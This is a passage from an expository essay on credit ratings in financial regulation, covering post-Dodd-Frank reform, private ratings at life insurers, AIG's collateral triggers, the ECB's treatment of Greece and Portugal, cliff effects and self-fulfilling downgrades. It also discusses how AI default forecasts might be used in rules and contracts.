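Some regulators replaced ratings with a formula. American banks can now calculate the capital for a slice of a securitisation from the capital the underlying loans would need, the losses that other slices would absorb first, and the share of loans seriously behind on payments. If the ten-mortgage pool described earlier contains ordinary home loans and every borrower is paying, the formula gives the senior slice the minimum risk weight of 20%, which was the weight for an AAA rating before the crisis. If three borrowers fall 90 days behind, the weight rises to about 50%.

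Nobody can shop around for a better result from the formula, and it reacts to missed payments without waiting for a rating committee. But it is as mechanical as the rating it replaced. It would have been just as reassuring about a new loan pool in 2006, because the borrowers had hardly had time to fall behind.

The SEC took five years to revise its rule for money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts. Since 1983 it had required these funds to buy only securities that had a high rating and that the fund's own board judged to carry minimal credit risk. SEC inspectors later found worrying variation in the quality of funds' own assessments, and SEC staff feared that removing ratings would also remove a minimum standard for those assessments. The SEC removed ratings from the eligibility test in 2015 and gave boards four factors to analyse, including the issuer's finances and its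 access to cash. In June 2023 it was still replacing ratings in other rules, this time with credit risk models (Lizarraga, 2023). Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act almost thirteen years before, as Peirce (2023) noted in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act*.

Partnoy thinks bank supervisors managed the change best. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks they could still consult ratings, but had to document other factors and make the final decision themselves. It expected more work on large or complicated investments than on small, simple ones.

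Many references to ratings survived because section 939A covered only federal regulations. Some federal statutes still require an investment-grade rating from two agencies for certain highway and water loans. State laws, international bank rules and private contracts also kept ratings. Partnoy found that the California public pension fund CalPERS had increased its reliance in 2015 by accepting ratings only from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

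Private investors had practical reasons to keep ratings. Trustees want a limit on risk that they can check without repeating the fund manager's analysis, and that the manager cannot adjust. "At least A from Moody's" meets both conditions, whereas "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" lets the manager decide what is adequate. A fund that switches to its own measure also has to explain it to clients and trading partners who already know what an A means. The FSB (2014) found that ratings persisted in private contracts, investment mandates and collateral agreements. It also warned against replacing them with a few other measures, such as the price of insurance against default, because investors would then herd around those measures instead.

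Between the signing of Dodd-Frank in July 2010 and January 2017, Moody's shares rose about 355%, while the S&P 500 rose 112%. Partnoy takes this as evidence that the reform failed to remove the licences. But if the agencies sell a useful common standard as well as a licence, they could have prospered even after a successful reform, so the rise in the share price doesn't show which explanation is right.

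### Private ratings at life insurers

Ratings stayed in the rules for American life insurers because the states regulate them and section 939A did not apply. The state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which converts a recognised agency's rating into its own scale. The converted rating determines how much capital the insurer needs. The original rating may be a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to the issuer and its investors.

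In 2024 the NAIC's analysts found that these private ratings seemed much higher than the grades its own valuation office would have given, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use* reports that the NAIC put the average gap at 2.74 notches in a paper it retracted after private capital groups and newer agencies objected. The figure is therefore weak evidence, whatever the reason for the retraction.

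A Columbia University study is better evidence because it uses actual losses. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports that private ratings were two to three notches higher than public ratings with the same risk of loss. A bond with a private BBB rating was about as likely to suffer a loss as one with a public BB+ or BB rating. On a $100 million bond, the NAIC's basic capital charge is about $1.5 million at BBB, $3.2 million at BB+ and $4.5 million at BB, so an insurer could be holding only a third to a half of the capital it should.

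Most of the private ratings come from Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS, the successor to the agency that Kisgen and Strahan studied. The data do not show which of the three agencies were generous. KBRA replies that even on the study's own assumptions, the industry would need only about $4 billion more capital (Insurance Business, *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*). That is small beside a fixed-income portfolio of about $4 trillion, but the shortfall may not be spread evenly. S&P Global (2026) found that many small insurers hold few or no privately rated bonds. The Royal Gazette reports that the losses, though unexpectedly high, were below 1% and came in fairly good years, so the record contains little evidence about bad years.

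Estimates of life insurers' exposure to private credit vary with the definition. *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that nearly half of life insurers' bonds are private placements, though many of these are conventional loans to established companies. Moody's counted securities with private letter ratings, no outside rating or no observable market price. These made up $807 billion, or 20% of the fixed-income portfolio, at the end of 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (Bloomberg, *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit*, 2026). ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* uses a narrower definition and puts the exposure at about 6% of general-account assets. In the third quarter of 2025, private letter ratings covered 9.7% of the bonds that life insurers bought, or nearly $30 billion, and almost 95%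 of these bonds counted as investment grade.

The warnings continued through 2026. In October, Moody's warned about rated note feeders, which hold a stake in a private credit fund and issue rated notes to an insurer. The insurer then owns something that counts as a bond and needs less capital than a direct stake in the fund. Moody's considers the credit risk in these vehicles untested, according to *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026). Moody's has an interest in this warning because it competes with the agencies that write most of the private ratings, but the structure does exist largely because of the capital rule.

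The NAIC still relies on ratings, but in August 2024 it gave its valuation office the power to challenge any rating that the office considers an unreasonable measure of risk. That power was due to take effect in January 2026, but the NAIC delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. In September the NAIC moved to add checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). This approach keeps the convenience of an automatic rule and makes someone responsible for exceptions, but it hasn't yet had a real test.

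AI forecasts would fit easily into a rule like the NAIC's because they are cheap and private, and a probability of default converts directly into a capital charge. An insurer could also rerun the forecaster until it got a lower probability.

### Rules that already copy a forecast

No published law or standard contract appears to use an AI forecaster's probability to trigger payment or regulation. But several rules and contracts already rely automatically on other forecasts. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures American home loans, requires a credit score of at least 580 for its smallest down payment, and a credit score is a statistical forecast of whether a borrower will fall behind. Some catastrophe bonds pay out according to a computer model's estimate of the damage from a storm or earthquake. The parties agree on the model in advance and leave a copy with a third party so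 that nobody can change it later.

MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on a blockchain, is the closest case to a rule that names a prediction market price. For each proposal, traders bet on what MetaDAO's digital token will be worth if the proposal passes and if it fails. The proposal passes automatically if the "pass" price is higher than the "fail" price by a set margin.

An automatic trigger can also be better than a human decision. In July 2020 the United Nations released $5.2 million for people in the path of floods in Bangladesh because river forecasts had crossed a threshold it had agreed to in advance. If officials had waited until they were sure, they would have sent the money after the flood.

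### Three hard cases

Suppose a supervisor requires a bank to consult an AI forecast before each large loan and to write down its reasons if it departs from the forecast. This rule can encourage mechanical reliance even though the bank still makes the decision, because agreeing with the forecast takes no work, while disagreeing takes an afternoon and leaves a written record that could look bad if the loan fails. The SEC's old rule for money market funds also combined outside credit ratings with a duty for funds to make their own judgments, and some funds carried out that duty badly.

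A loan officer who is less accurate than a forecaster can still improve on the forecast, but only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the officer's typical error is twice the forecaster's. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the forecast's weight in the best combined estimate is (4 − 2*ρ*) / (5 − 4*ρ*). With independent errors, the forecast gets 80% of the weight, and the average squared error is 20% lower than the forecaster's alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the forecast gets all the weight, so the officer adds nothing. An officer who sees the forecast first will probably move towards it and copy its mistakes. The supervisor should therefore have the bank record its own estimate before it sees the forecast, and explain any large gap between the two, whichever it uses.

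A margin rule that sets collateral directly from a forecast is mechanical by design. Suppose a derivatives contract requires a company to post collateral equal to $100 million times its forecast risk of default. At 5%, the company posts $5 million. With the noise assumed in the earlier forecast-shopping example, about two runs in three fall between 3% and 8%, so the company might have to find another $3 million overnight because the forecaster ran again. Under the FSB's principles, firms should not use rating changes as automatic triggers for large collateral calls. The principles recommend frequent payments that follow market prices instead. Updating the forecast daily would make the calls smaller, but a coding error in the forecaster would still move cash under every contract that used its forecasts.

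The parties can defend such a contract by saying that they judged the forecaster when they signed and don't want to argue about each number. That is reasonable if they average many runs, name the version of the system and let either side dispute an answer. But they can't easily deposit a copy of an AI forecaster with a third party, as they can with a storm model, because it runs on another company's frontier model, which may be unavailable in a few years. The defence also weakens as more contracts use the same number, since outsiders then bear some of the losses from an error.

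The hardest case is an official who is allowed to depart from the forecast but never does. No rule compels him, so his reliance isn't strictly mechanical, although the outcome is the same. His record doesn't prove that he has stopped judging the forecasts, because if they are much better than his own judgement, he should nearly always follow them. His employer can test him by planting faulty forecasts, much as airports test screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. If one file in 50 contains a forecast made from the wrong company's accounts, an official who reads his files should catch most of these errors.

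European law already treats some forecasts as decisions, even when the person using them is formally free to depart from them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that scores how likely people are to repay. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The person scored then has protections such as the right to contest the outcome. The ruling covers decisions about individuals, so a company refused a loan because of its score could not use it.

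### The cost of ignoring the best forecast

If an AI forecast is the best one available, a rule against using it will make decisions worse. In the loan officer example, removing the forecast quadruples the average squared error. Mollengarden makes the same objection to section 939A. Congress wanted to cure overreliance, but that term implies that some reliance is right, and he doubts that Congress can order investors to be independent.

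Research on human judgement supports him. William Grove and colleagues (2000) compared formulas with expert judgement across 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that the more often managers overruled a job test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. Letting people depart from a good forecast can therefore do harm, especially if they are overconfident.

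This is a strong argument against forbidding banks or officials to consult AI forecasts, or to follow them routinely in small decisions. A credit union with no analysts will probably lend more sensibly with a good forecast than without one. But the argument is much weaker as a reason to name one provider in a rule, because the best forecaster this year may not be the best in five years. Legal recognition also lets a forecaster attract customers for reasons other than accuracy, as the DBRS case showed.

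A regulator that wants to use AI forecasts should therefore set a standard of accuracy on similar questions and accept any provider that meets it. It could also adopt two of the FSB's suggestions for ratings, by limiting the share of a portfolio that relies only on outside forecasts and requiring more capital for loans that a bank has not assessed itself. Any rule that refers to an AI forecast should expire after three years unless the regulator shows from the forecaster's record that its forecasts are still accurate enough to use. Renewal would take work and could become a formality. But the Comptroller's 1936 rule had no expiry date, and American regulators were still removing ratings from their rules in 2023.

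## Cliff effects: small changes in a forecast that force large actions

A cliff effect is a large action that a rule forces when a rating or forecast crosses a threshold by a small amount. An expiry date limits how long a rule can rely on an outdated forecaster, but a cliff effect can do damage in one day.

Mechanical reliance on a forecast does not always produce a cliff. The margin rule described earlier sets collateral at $100 million times the forecast risk of default, so if the forecast rises from 1.9% to 2.1%, the company must post only another $200,000. A contract that required no collateral below 2% and $20 million at 2% or above would be just as mechanical, but the same rise would require the company to post $20 million.

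A cliff also differs from an ordinary price reaction because it forces people to act, even if they have learned nothing new and consider the change trivial. In an ordinary reaction, such as when a company loses its biggest customer, bonds fall because investors think the company has become riskier, and each investor decides how much to sell. Forced and voluntary reactions often happen on the same day, which makes it hard to measure how much harm the threshold itself did.

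### AIG's rating triggers

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the American insurance group AIG, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to cover the loss if a security defaults. In September 2008 about $72 billion of AIG's swaps covered CDOs, most of which had some exposure to subprime mortgages. The contracts required AIG to post collateral to protect buyers in case it could not pay. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the bank rescues, the amount depended on the CDO's market value and rating and on AIG's own rating.

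AIG had held an AAA rating from S&P since 1983, and in some contracts that rating reduced or removed the need for collateral. S&P cut it to AA+ and then AA in 2005, and to AA- in May 2008. In August 2008 AIG told investors what further downgrades could cost. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reproduces the estimates:

| AIG's rating (Moody's / S&P) | Extra collateral | Extra payments if contracts ended early |
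|---|---|---|
| A1 / A+, one notch lower | up to $13.3 billion | up to $4.6 billion |
| A2 / A, two notches lower | a further $1.2 billion | up to a further $0.8 billion |

The first notch of a downgrade could therefore cost AIG up to $17.9 billion and the second only $2 billion. AIG doubted that every trading partner would end its contracts, because some would have lost profitable deals. The parent company had $17.6 billion in cash at the start of July.

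AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008 describes what happened next. On Friday 12 September, S&P warned that it might cut AIG's rating by one to three notches. The shares fell to $12.14 that day, from $22.76 four days earlier, and two subsidiaries could not replace all their maturing short-term debt. AIG looked for new capital over the weekend but received no offer it could use in time. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. That morning two banks began trying to arrange a $75 billion loan for AIG. Late in the afternoon, S&P cut AIG by three notches to A-, and Moody's and Fitch cut it by two.

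AIG estimated that the downgrades would soon cost it more than $20 billion. By Tuesday the bank loan had failed, and trading partners were withholding payments and refusing to deal with AIG even with collateral. That night its board accepted a loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The facility was for $85 billion, and the government ended up owning almost 80% of the company, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009). In the 15 days or so after the downgrades, AIG Financial Products had to pay out about $32 billion, partly because market values were also falling.

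Securities lending also drained AIG's cash. AIG had lent out securities in exchange for cash and invested much of it in mortgage securities, and between 12 and 30 September the borrowers asked for about $24 billion back. The downgrades reflected real problems, since most of the CDOs that Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006 later missed payments. AIG might have needed a rescue even without the rating clauses, but the clauses made its largest bills fall due when nobody would lend to it. The CDO swaps that required AIG to buy the defaulted security did not produce a loss from an actual default until the last quarter of 2008, and that first loss was only $15 million.

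Federal Reserve officials told the GAO that AIG's ratings were also a critical consideration in the later assistance, because another downgrade would have drained more cash under the clauses.

### The European Central Bank's minimum rating

The European Central Bank (ECB) lends to banks against collateral and normally accepts bonds only if they meet a minimum rating. Banks cannot use a bond rated below that minimum at all, which is in effect a 100% haircut. When recognised agencies disagree, the most favourable rating counts, a principle that the Banco de Portugal's *Anexo Instrução nº 16/2006* (2006) calls the "first-best rule".

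After Lehman's failure, the ECB lowered its minimum rating for collateral from A- to BBB-, and it planned to restore A- at the end of 2010. By early April 2010, S&P and Fitch rated Greece BBB+, and only Moody's still rated it above A-. Under the old minimum, a Moody's downgrade below A- would have excluded Greek bonds. The ECB had already dropped the plan in March amid concern about Greek debt, ForexLive reported. It also announced haircuts that would rise gradually as ratings fell from BBB+ to BBB-. But Treeck reported in April that the new scale did not apply to government bonds, which kept a flat 5% additional haircut below A-.

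S&P cut Greece to junk on 27 April 2010. On 3 May, before Moody's and Fitch had followed, the European Central Bank (ECB) suspended its minimum credit rating for Greek government bonds. In its formal decision, the ECB (2010) explained that its council had assessed Greece's new economic programme and considered the bonds good enough, "irrespective of any external credit assessment". The ECB's rules had always allowed it to use any information it thought relevant. In July 2011 it made the same exception for Portugal, two days after Moody's cut that country to junk.

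The suspension kept Greek banks from suddenly losing the use of their main collateral. But it was a poor judgement about credit, and S&P's junk rating was a better forecast, because in March 2012 Greece imposed losses of more than half the face value on its private bondholders. The ECB was entitled to put the stability of the banks first, but investors also learned that it might relax the threshold for a government in trouble.

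Portugal left its rescue programme in 2014 and could no longer count on an exception to the ECB's minimum rating. By 2016 Fitch, Moody's and S&P all rated it junk. The Canadian agency DBRS rated it BBB (low), the lowest investment grade, and that rating alone kept its bonds eligible for the ECB's purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Portugal Keeps Credit Rating That Ensures Eligibility for QE* (2016). In *Portugal on the brink*, Mayer and Gehringer (2016) expected that a cut by DBRS would probably force the country into a new rescue and stop its banks from regularly using its bonds to borrow from the ECB.

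The smallest of the four recognised agencies could therefore have set all this off by lowering its rating one notch. GlobalCapital's *Any Port in a ratings storm* asked why the ECB gave one rating more weight than the majority's view. A majority rule would already have excluded Portugal. The first-best rule was more lenient, but it made Portugal's eligibility depend on the last favourable agency. DBRS kept its rating on 21 October 2016, and Portugal relied on it until S&P restored the country to investment grade in September 2017.

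Fergus McCormick of DBRS said in Euromoney's *Rating review puts Portugal on edge* that the agency did not factor in the repercussions of its own decisions. "We can't work in a circle," he said. But if a downgrade makes default more likely, a forecast that leaves out that effect is incomplete.

### How a trigger can make a downgrade come true

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models this feedback loop. In the model, a company pays a higher interest rate on its debt as its rating falls, and its owners default when the company is no longer worth keeping. The agency is unbiased and aims only to match each rating to the true risk of default. If it becomes stricter, the company pays more interest and the owners default sooner, which makes the stricter ratings accurate.

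In a simplified example, a company owes $1 billion. It pays 5% interest ($50 million a year) if it is rated investment grade and 9% ($90 million) if it is rated junk. Its income next year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $25 million, and it defaults if that income doesn't cover the interest. The agency rates a company investment grade if its default risk is below 5%.

| Expected income | Default risk with an investment-grade rating | Default risk with a junk rating |
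|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.3% | 34% |
| $90 million | 5.5% | 50% |

When expected income is $100 million, either rating would be accurate, because the company's default risk depends on which one the agency gives it. When expected income falls to $90 million, only the junk rating is accurate, so the agency has to downgrade. The default risk then jumps from 2.3% to 50%. If the interest rate had been fixed at 5%, the same fall in income would have raised the risk only to 5.5%.

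Manso calls the two outcomes the soft and tough equilibria. In his numerical example, bankruptcy destroys about 10% of the value of the company's assets in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one. He finds two equilibria when earnings tend to return to a normal level, but there is only one if earnings grow or shrink at random around a constant trend, as in many standard models. The model explains how a small shock can cause a collapse, but not how often that happens.

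The agencies struggled with the same problem after Enron, whose downgrade had entitled lenders to demand repayment. In December 2001 S&P argued that "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense", but by 2004 it accepted that ratings could reflect triggers in advance. Moody's found in 2002 that 87.5% of the companies it surveyed had rating triggers in their contracts, and it began testing whether each company could survive if its triggers took effect. Manso objects that failing such a test does not prove that a company deserves a downgrade, because the higher rating may be accurate as long as the agency keeps it.

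Manso proposes that the company pay the agency a small fee until the company defaults, which would give the agency a reason to choose the soft outcome whenever both outcomes are accurate. This is risky, given the evidence on fees. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a company if the downgrade would raise its interest costs. That alone could be the sensible leniency Manso recommends. But the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests that fees also influenced the ratings.

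With two agencies, the outcome in Manso's model depends on which rating the contract uses. If it uses the lower one, only the tough outcome is possible, because either agency can bring it about alone. If it uses the higher one, only the soft outcome is possible. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts with triggers, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average.

### A forecaster that crosses the line without any news

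A lender could easily replace the ratings in a collateral rule with an AI forecaster's probabilities. The European Central Bank already equates its minimum rating for collateral with a default probability of up to 0.40%.

Suppose a lender holds €10 billion of one issuer's bonds as collateral. The haircut is 5% if an AI forecaster puts the issuer's risk of default within a year below 2%, and 25% if the forecast is 2% or more. If the forecast rises from 1.9% to 2.1%, the amount the lender will lend against the bonds falls from €9.5 billion to €7.5 billion. The borrower has to find €2 billion in cash, or about €2.7 billion more of the same bonds.

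The forecaster cannot justify very different actions for forecast default rates of 1.9% and 2.1%. Distinguishing those two rates would take outcomes from roughly 20,000 independent issuers, far more than any provider is likely to have on record.

The forecast can also cross the line when nothing has happened, because single runs differ. If they vary around 1.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about 37% of them will be 2% or higher. A lender that runs the forecaster once a day then has a 90% chance of triggering the call within five days. This assumes about a third of the noise in the earlier forecast-shopping example. A rating committee that meets once a year has far fewer chances to cross a line by accident.

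### What the remedies cost

A sloping schedule removes the step. If the haircut is 5% plus ten times the default probability, a rise in the probability from 1.9% to 2.1% raises the haircut from 24% to 26%, and the borrower has to find €200 million instead of €2 billion. But at 1.9% the haircut is now 24% instead of 5%, so the borrower has to provide €1.9 billion more cover even if the forecast doesn't change. A ramp could split this burden between borrower and lender. The haircut could stay at 5% up to a probability of 1%, rise evenly to 25% at 3%, and stay there. The same rise in probability would still require €200 million, and the haircut at 1.9% would be 14%. The lender would have less protection than under the step rule when the probability is between 2% and 3%.

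A slope also turns noise into frequent small calls. With the same variation between runs, the required cover would typically differ by about €400 million from one day's run to the next. The lender therefore also needs to average runs. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation from 0.3 points to 0.03, and the typical difference to about €40 million. A minimum size for calls could remove most of the remaining ones.

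At $8 a run, averaging costs very little compared with a €2 billion call. The figures below show how the choice of method changes the risk of a false call if the lender keeps the step rule. They assume that every forecaster's typical answer is 1.9% and that their noise is independent.

| How the lender reads the forecast | Chance of a €2 billion call with no news |
|---|---|
| One run | 37% |
| Average of 10 runs | 15% |
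| Average of 100 runs | under 0.1% |
| Three forecasters, any one at 2% or more | 75% |
| Three forecasters, at least two at 2% or more | 31% |
| Three forecasters, all at 2% or more | 5% |

Averaging helps less when the typical answer is closer to the 2% threshold. If it is exactly 2%, half of all averages will trigger the call, however many runs they include. Averaging also does not remove mistakes that every run makes, such as trusting the same false news report. Averaging over several days would dilute such a mistake but slow the response. If the true risk jumped from 1.5% to 3% overnight, a ten-day average would not reach 2% until the fourth day, and AIG went from a warning to a rescue in four days.

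Using several forecasters helps less than the table suggests, because their errors are not fully independent. Each rule for combining them also has a weakness. If any one forecaster can trigger the call, noise will trigger it most of the time. If all of them must agree to trigger it, the borrower needs only one favourable forecaster, as Portugal had in DBRS, and that forecaster comes under pressure to stay favourable. Requiring two out of three avoids both extremes but reduces noise less than running one forecaster ten times.

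A notice period gives the borrower time to find the money. Over ten working days, a €2 billion collateral call comes to €200 million a day. If the issuer's risk of default is 2.1% a year, spread evenly, the chance that it defaults in those two weeks is only about 0.08%. But defaults cluster after bad news, when the lender most needs the collateral. Notice can also start a run. S&P's Friday warning gave AIG a weekend to look for capital, but AIG's trading partners also learned from it that large collateral calls might be coming. DBRS announced its 2017 review dates for Portugal four months ahead, which gave investors time to prepare but also fixed the days on which they would worry. Notice works best when the call is private and modest, and a slope makes modest calls more likely than a cliff does.

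Human review can stop a call that makes no sense, as the ECB's council tried to do for Greece. But the ECB was a public body concerned with the whole banking system, while AIG's trading partners had good reason to take the collateral. A private lender's reviewer may favour a valued client or wait too long. The reviewer should therefore decide only whether anything besides the forecast has changed. They can rerun the same version of the forecaster on the documents it had before the forecast crossed 2%. If the average of those runs is also above 2%, the new documents did not cause the crossing, and the lender should find out whether the system or the earlier forecast was at fault before it calls for €2 billion.

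Cliffs also encourage gaming. If the extra cover costs the borrower 1% a year, pushing the forecast from 2.1% to 1.9% saves it €20 million a year under the step rule but only €2 million under the slope. Some temptation remains under the slope, because a lower forecast saves money at every level and not just near 2%, so the lender should still choose the question, the documents and the number of runs itself.

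The case is strongest for the sloping schedule and for averaging same-day runs, since the arithmetic supports both and averaging costs almost nothing. Some decisions cannot be made gradual, because a lender either renews a loan or does not. The lender can then use two thresholds, refusing new loans once the averaged forecast reaches 2.2% and resuming only when it falls below 1.8%. If the forecasts center on 1.9% and the lender averages ten runs, noise would stop the lending less than once in a thousand tries. The drawback is that the lender will keep lending to some borrowers whose true risk is 2.1%, and keep refusing some whose risk has fallen back to 1.9%.

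## Forecasts that change what they predict

If a lender stops lending to any company whose forecast risk of default reaches 2.2%, the forecast raises the risk it estimates, because a company that cannot renew its loans is more likely to default.

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the chance of the event it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient is likely to return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home.

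Many forecasts have no effect on the event they predict. A storm warning can save lives, but it does not move the storm. It is often hard to tell whether a forecast changed the outcome or only preceded it. S&P cut Greece's credit rating to junk in April 2010, and Greece imposed losses on its bondholders in March 2012. That sequence is equally consistent with the downgrade causing the default and with S&P foreseeing it. Deciding between these explanations requires working out what would have happened to Greece without the downgrade.

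### The loop from downgrade to default

Suppose a government's debt equals 100% of GDP and it has to replace a fifth of that debt every year. If a downgrade raises the interest rate on new borrowing by three percentage points, interest costs rise by 0.6% of GDP in the first year, and by 3% of GDP a year once all the debt has been replaced. The government then has to borrow more, raise taxes or cut spending. More borrowing adds to the debt, while higher taxes and lower spending can shrink the economy, so default may become more likely either way, making the next downgrade look justified. The effect is stronger when a downgrade crosses a threshold that forces investors to sell.

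In a panic, a forecast of default can help cause one within weeks. Investors who fear that others will stop lending have a reason to stop first, and a government that could have paid its debts over time then can't borrow to replace the ones falling due. Phenomenal World's *Rating Sovereigns* (2022) argues that agencies then have to downgrade the country regardless of its finances, because a default by an investment-grade government would disgrace them. South Korea's rating fell from AA- to B+ within four months in 1997 and had recovered to A- six years later. Moody's cut Ireland by ten notches, to junk, between 2009 and 2011, and Irish ratings later recovered to A+.

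Such recoveries suggest that the ratings had fallen too far. But both countries received large international loans, which removed much of the danger, so the low ratings may have been reasonable at the time. A downgrade can even help prevent the default it warns of, if it frightens a government into reform or its neighbours into a rescue.

### Did downgrades deepen the crises?

The best-known study of the loop, Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz's *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (1999), concerns the East Asian crisis. The economists used Moody's ratings of 17 countries from 1989 to 1998 to estimate how ratings depended on growth, inflation, debt and other economic figures, then compared each actual rating with the one these figures implied. Before the crisis, Moody's rated Korea about two notches higher than the figures implied, and Thailand one or two. During 1997 it cut Korea by six notches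 and Thailand by five, leaving both with junk ratings that the figures never justified. The economists suggest that the agencies, having missed the crisis, became harsher to rebuild their reputations.

In 1998 the ratings implied by the economic figures fell towards the actual ones. Ferri and his co-authors say this may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the downgrades drove capital away and so weakened the economies until they matched their ratings. But the implied ratings would also have fallen towards the actual ones if Moody's had correctly foreseen the slump. Their model also explains only about a third of the variation in ratings, so part of the gap between implied and actual ratings may reflect weaknesses that the model left out. Kaminsky and Schmukler report that Mora, in a later study, agreed that ratings exaggerate booms and busts but doubted that the downgrades had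 made borrowing more expensive.

Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs*, applied a similar method to the euro area crisis, using Fitch's ratings of 26 mostly rich countries from 1999 to 2010. In 2009 and 2010, Fitch rated Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain 2.3 notches lower than the economic figures implied, or 1.3 notches lower after adjusting for lasting differences between countries. The economists then isolated the part of each rating that the figures did not explain, and found that governments with unexplained low ratings paid more to borrow.

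The economists' largest estimate links the unexplained markdown of the four countries to about 3.7 percentage points of extra interest, but the calculation can't separate the markdown's effect from other causes. It uses the same markdown, 2.3 notches, for all four countries in both years, so anything else that raised their interest rates in 2009 and 2010 would have produced the same result, including investors' own doubts about Greek accounts. In weekly data, the economists could not rule out for any of the four countries that ratings drove interest rates, but for two they could rule out that interest rates drove ratings. They warn that their conclusions depend on how closely their model resembles Fitch's methods. An unexplained downgrade may also have been a good forecast, since Greece, Ireland and Portugal all needed rescues by mid-2011.

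Daily data are better for separating cause from effect, because bond prices react to an announcement within hours. Afonso, Furceri and Gomes, in *Credit ratings and the Euro Area sovereign debt crisis*, found that yields across the European Union responded to rating announcements, especially negative ones, that investors had not anticipated the announcements, and that ratings and yields influenced each other. *Credit Rating Agency Announcements and the Eurozone Sovereign Debt Crises*, a study of 2011 and 2012, found that downgrades raised French, Italian and Spanish yields, and found no sign that yields had prompted the downgrades. De Santis, in *The Euro area sovereign debt crisis*, attributes daily yields from September 2008 to August 2011 to fear across the region, each country's own credit risk and a spillover from Greece. Bad news in one country could therefore start the loop between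 ratings and yields in another.

Other evidence suggests that the agencies mostly followed events. Thailand gave up its currency peg in July 1997, but S&P did not downgrade the country until September, and the agencies did not start downgrading Korea until October. *Rating Agencies* (Url, 2012) examined four countries on Europe's periphery from 1994 to 2011 and found no vicious circle of rising interest rates and downgrades. Changes in investors' appetite for risk explained more than half of the variation in the gap between a government's interest rate and that of a safe country.

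These findings are compatible if a downgrade pushes up yields but seldom starts a spiral by itself. There is fairly strong evidence that downgrades raise borrowing costs, but only weak evidence that those higher costs then caused a default, because rich countries rarely default and the ones that came close received help.

### Companies capped by their government's rating

Agencies seldom rate a company above its government. When they downgrade a country, they tend to downgrade its strongest companies too, even if nothing about those businesses has changed. Slightly weaker companies can keep their ratings. By comparing the two groups, researchers can measure the effect of a downgrade that contains little news about the company.

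*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compared 73 companies rated at or above their government with similar companies rated below it. In the year of a sovereign downgrade, the first group, whose ratings were subject to a cap tied to the government's, cut investment from 26.6% to 17.7% of their capital, a fall of 8.9 percentage points. The comparison companies cut theirs by 2.6 points. According to Gillum's (2017) summary of the study, which has the same title, yields on the capped companies' bonds rose by 0.34 percentage points more than the comparison companies' over three months and 0.61 points more over six.

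This is the best evidence that a rating can do harm by itself, because the companies that suffered most had better credit than those that suffered less. The sample is small, though, and a government in trouble may hurt its leading companies in other ways. To limit this problem, the researchers matched companies on country, year, size, state ownership and exposure to government spending, among other things.

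Banks showed the same pattern. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found that after a sovereign downgrade, banks with the same rating as their government cut lending and raised the price of loans more than similar banks with lower ratings. The higher-rated banks also cut lending to foreign borrowers, which a slump in demand at home would not explain. Less investment and lending mean less tax revenue, so some of the damage falls on the government itself. CCSI's *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026) reports that the government's rating still effectively caps the ratings of domestic borrowers in developing economies.

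### African governments and the charge of bias

African governments complain that agencies downgrade them too readily and that the downgrades make their debts harder to service. Ghana's finance minister, Ken Ofori-Atta, asked whether the agencies were tipping the world "into the first circle of Dante's Inferno".

The pandemic provided a rough test. UN DESA's policy note *Credit Rating Agencies and developing economies* counted the three large agencies' downgrades from the end of January 2020 to the end of February 2021. The agencies cut the ratings of emerging and developing countries by 125 notches in total and those of advanced economies by six, although advanced economies had 29% of the ratings. They downgraded 41% of their ratings in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet advanced economies shrank by 4.9% in 2020, about twice as much as emerging and developing ones, and their public debt rose by 20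 percentage points of GDP, compared with nine.

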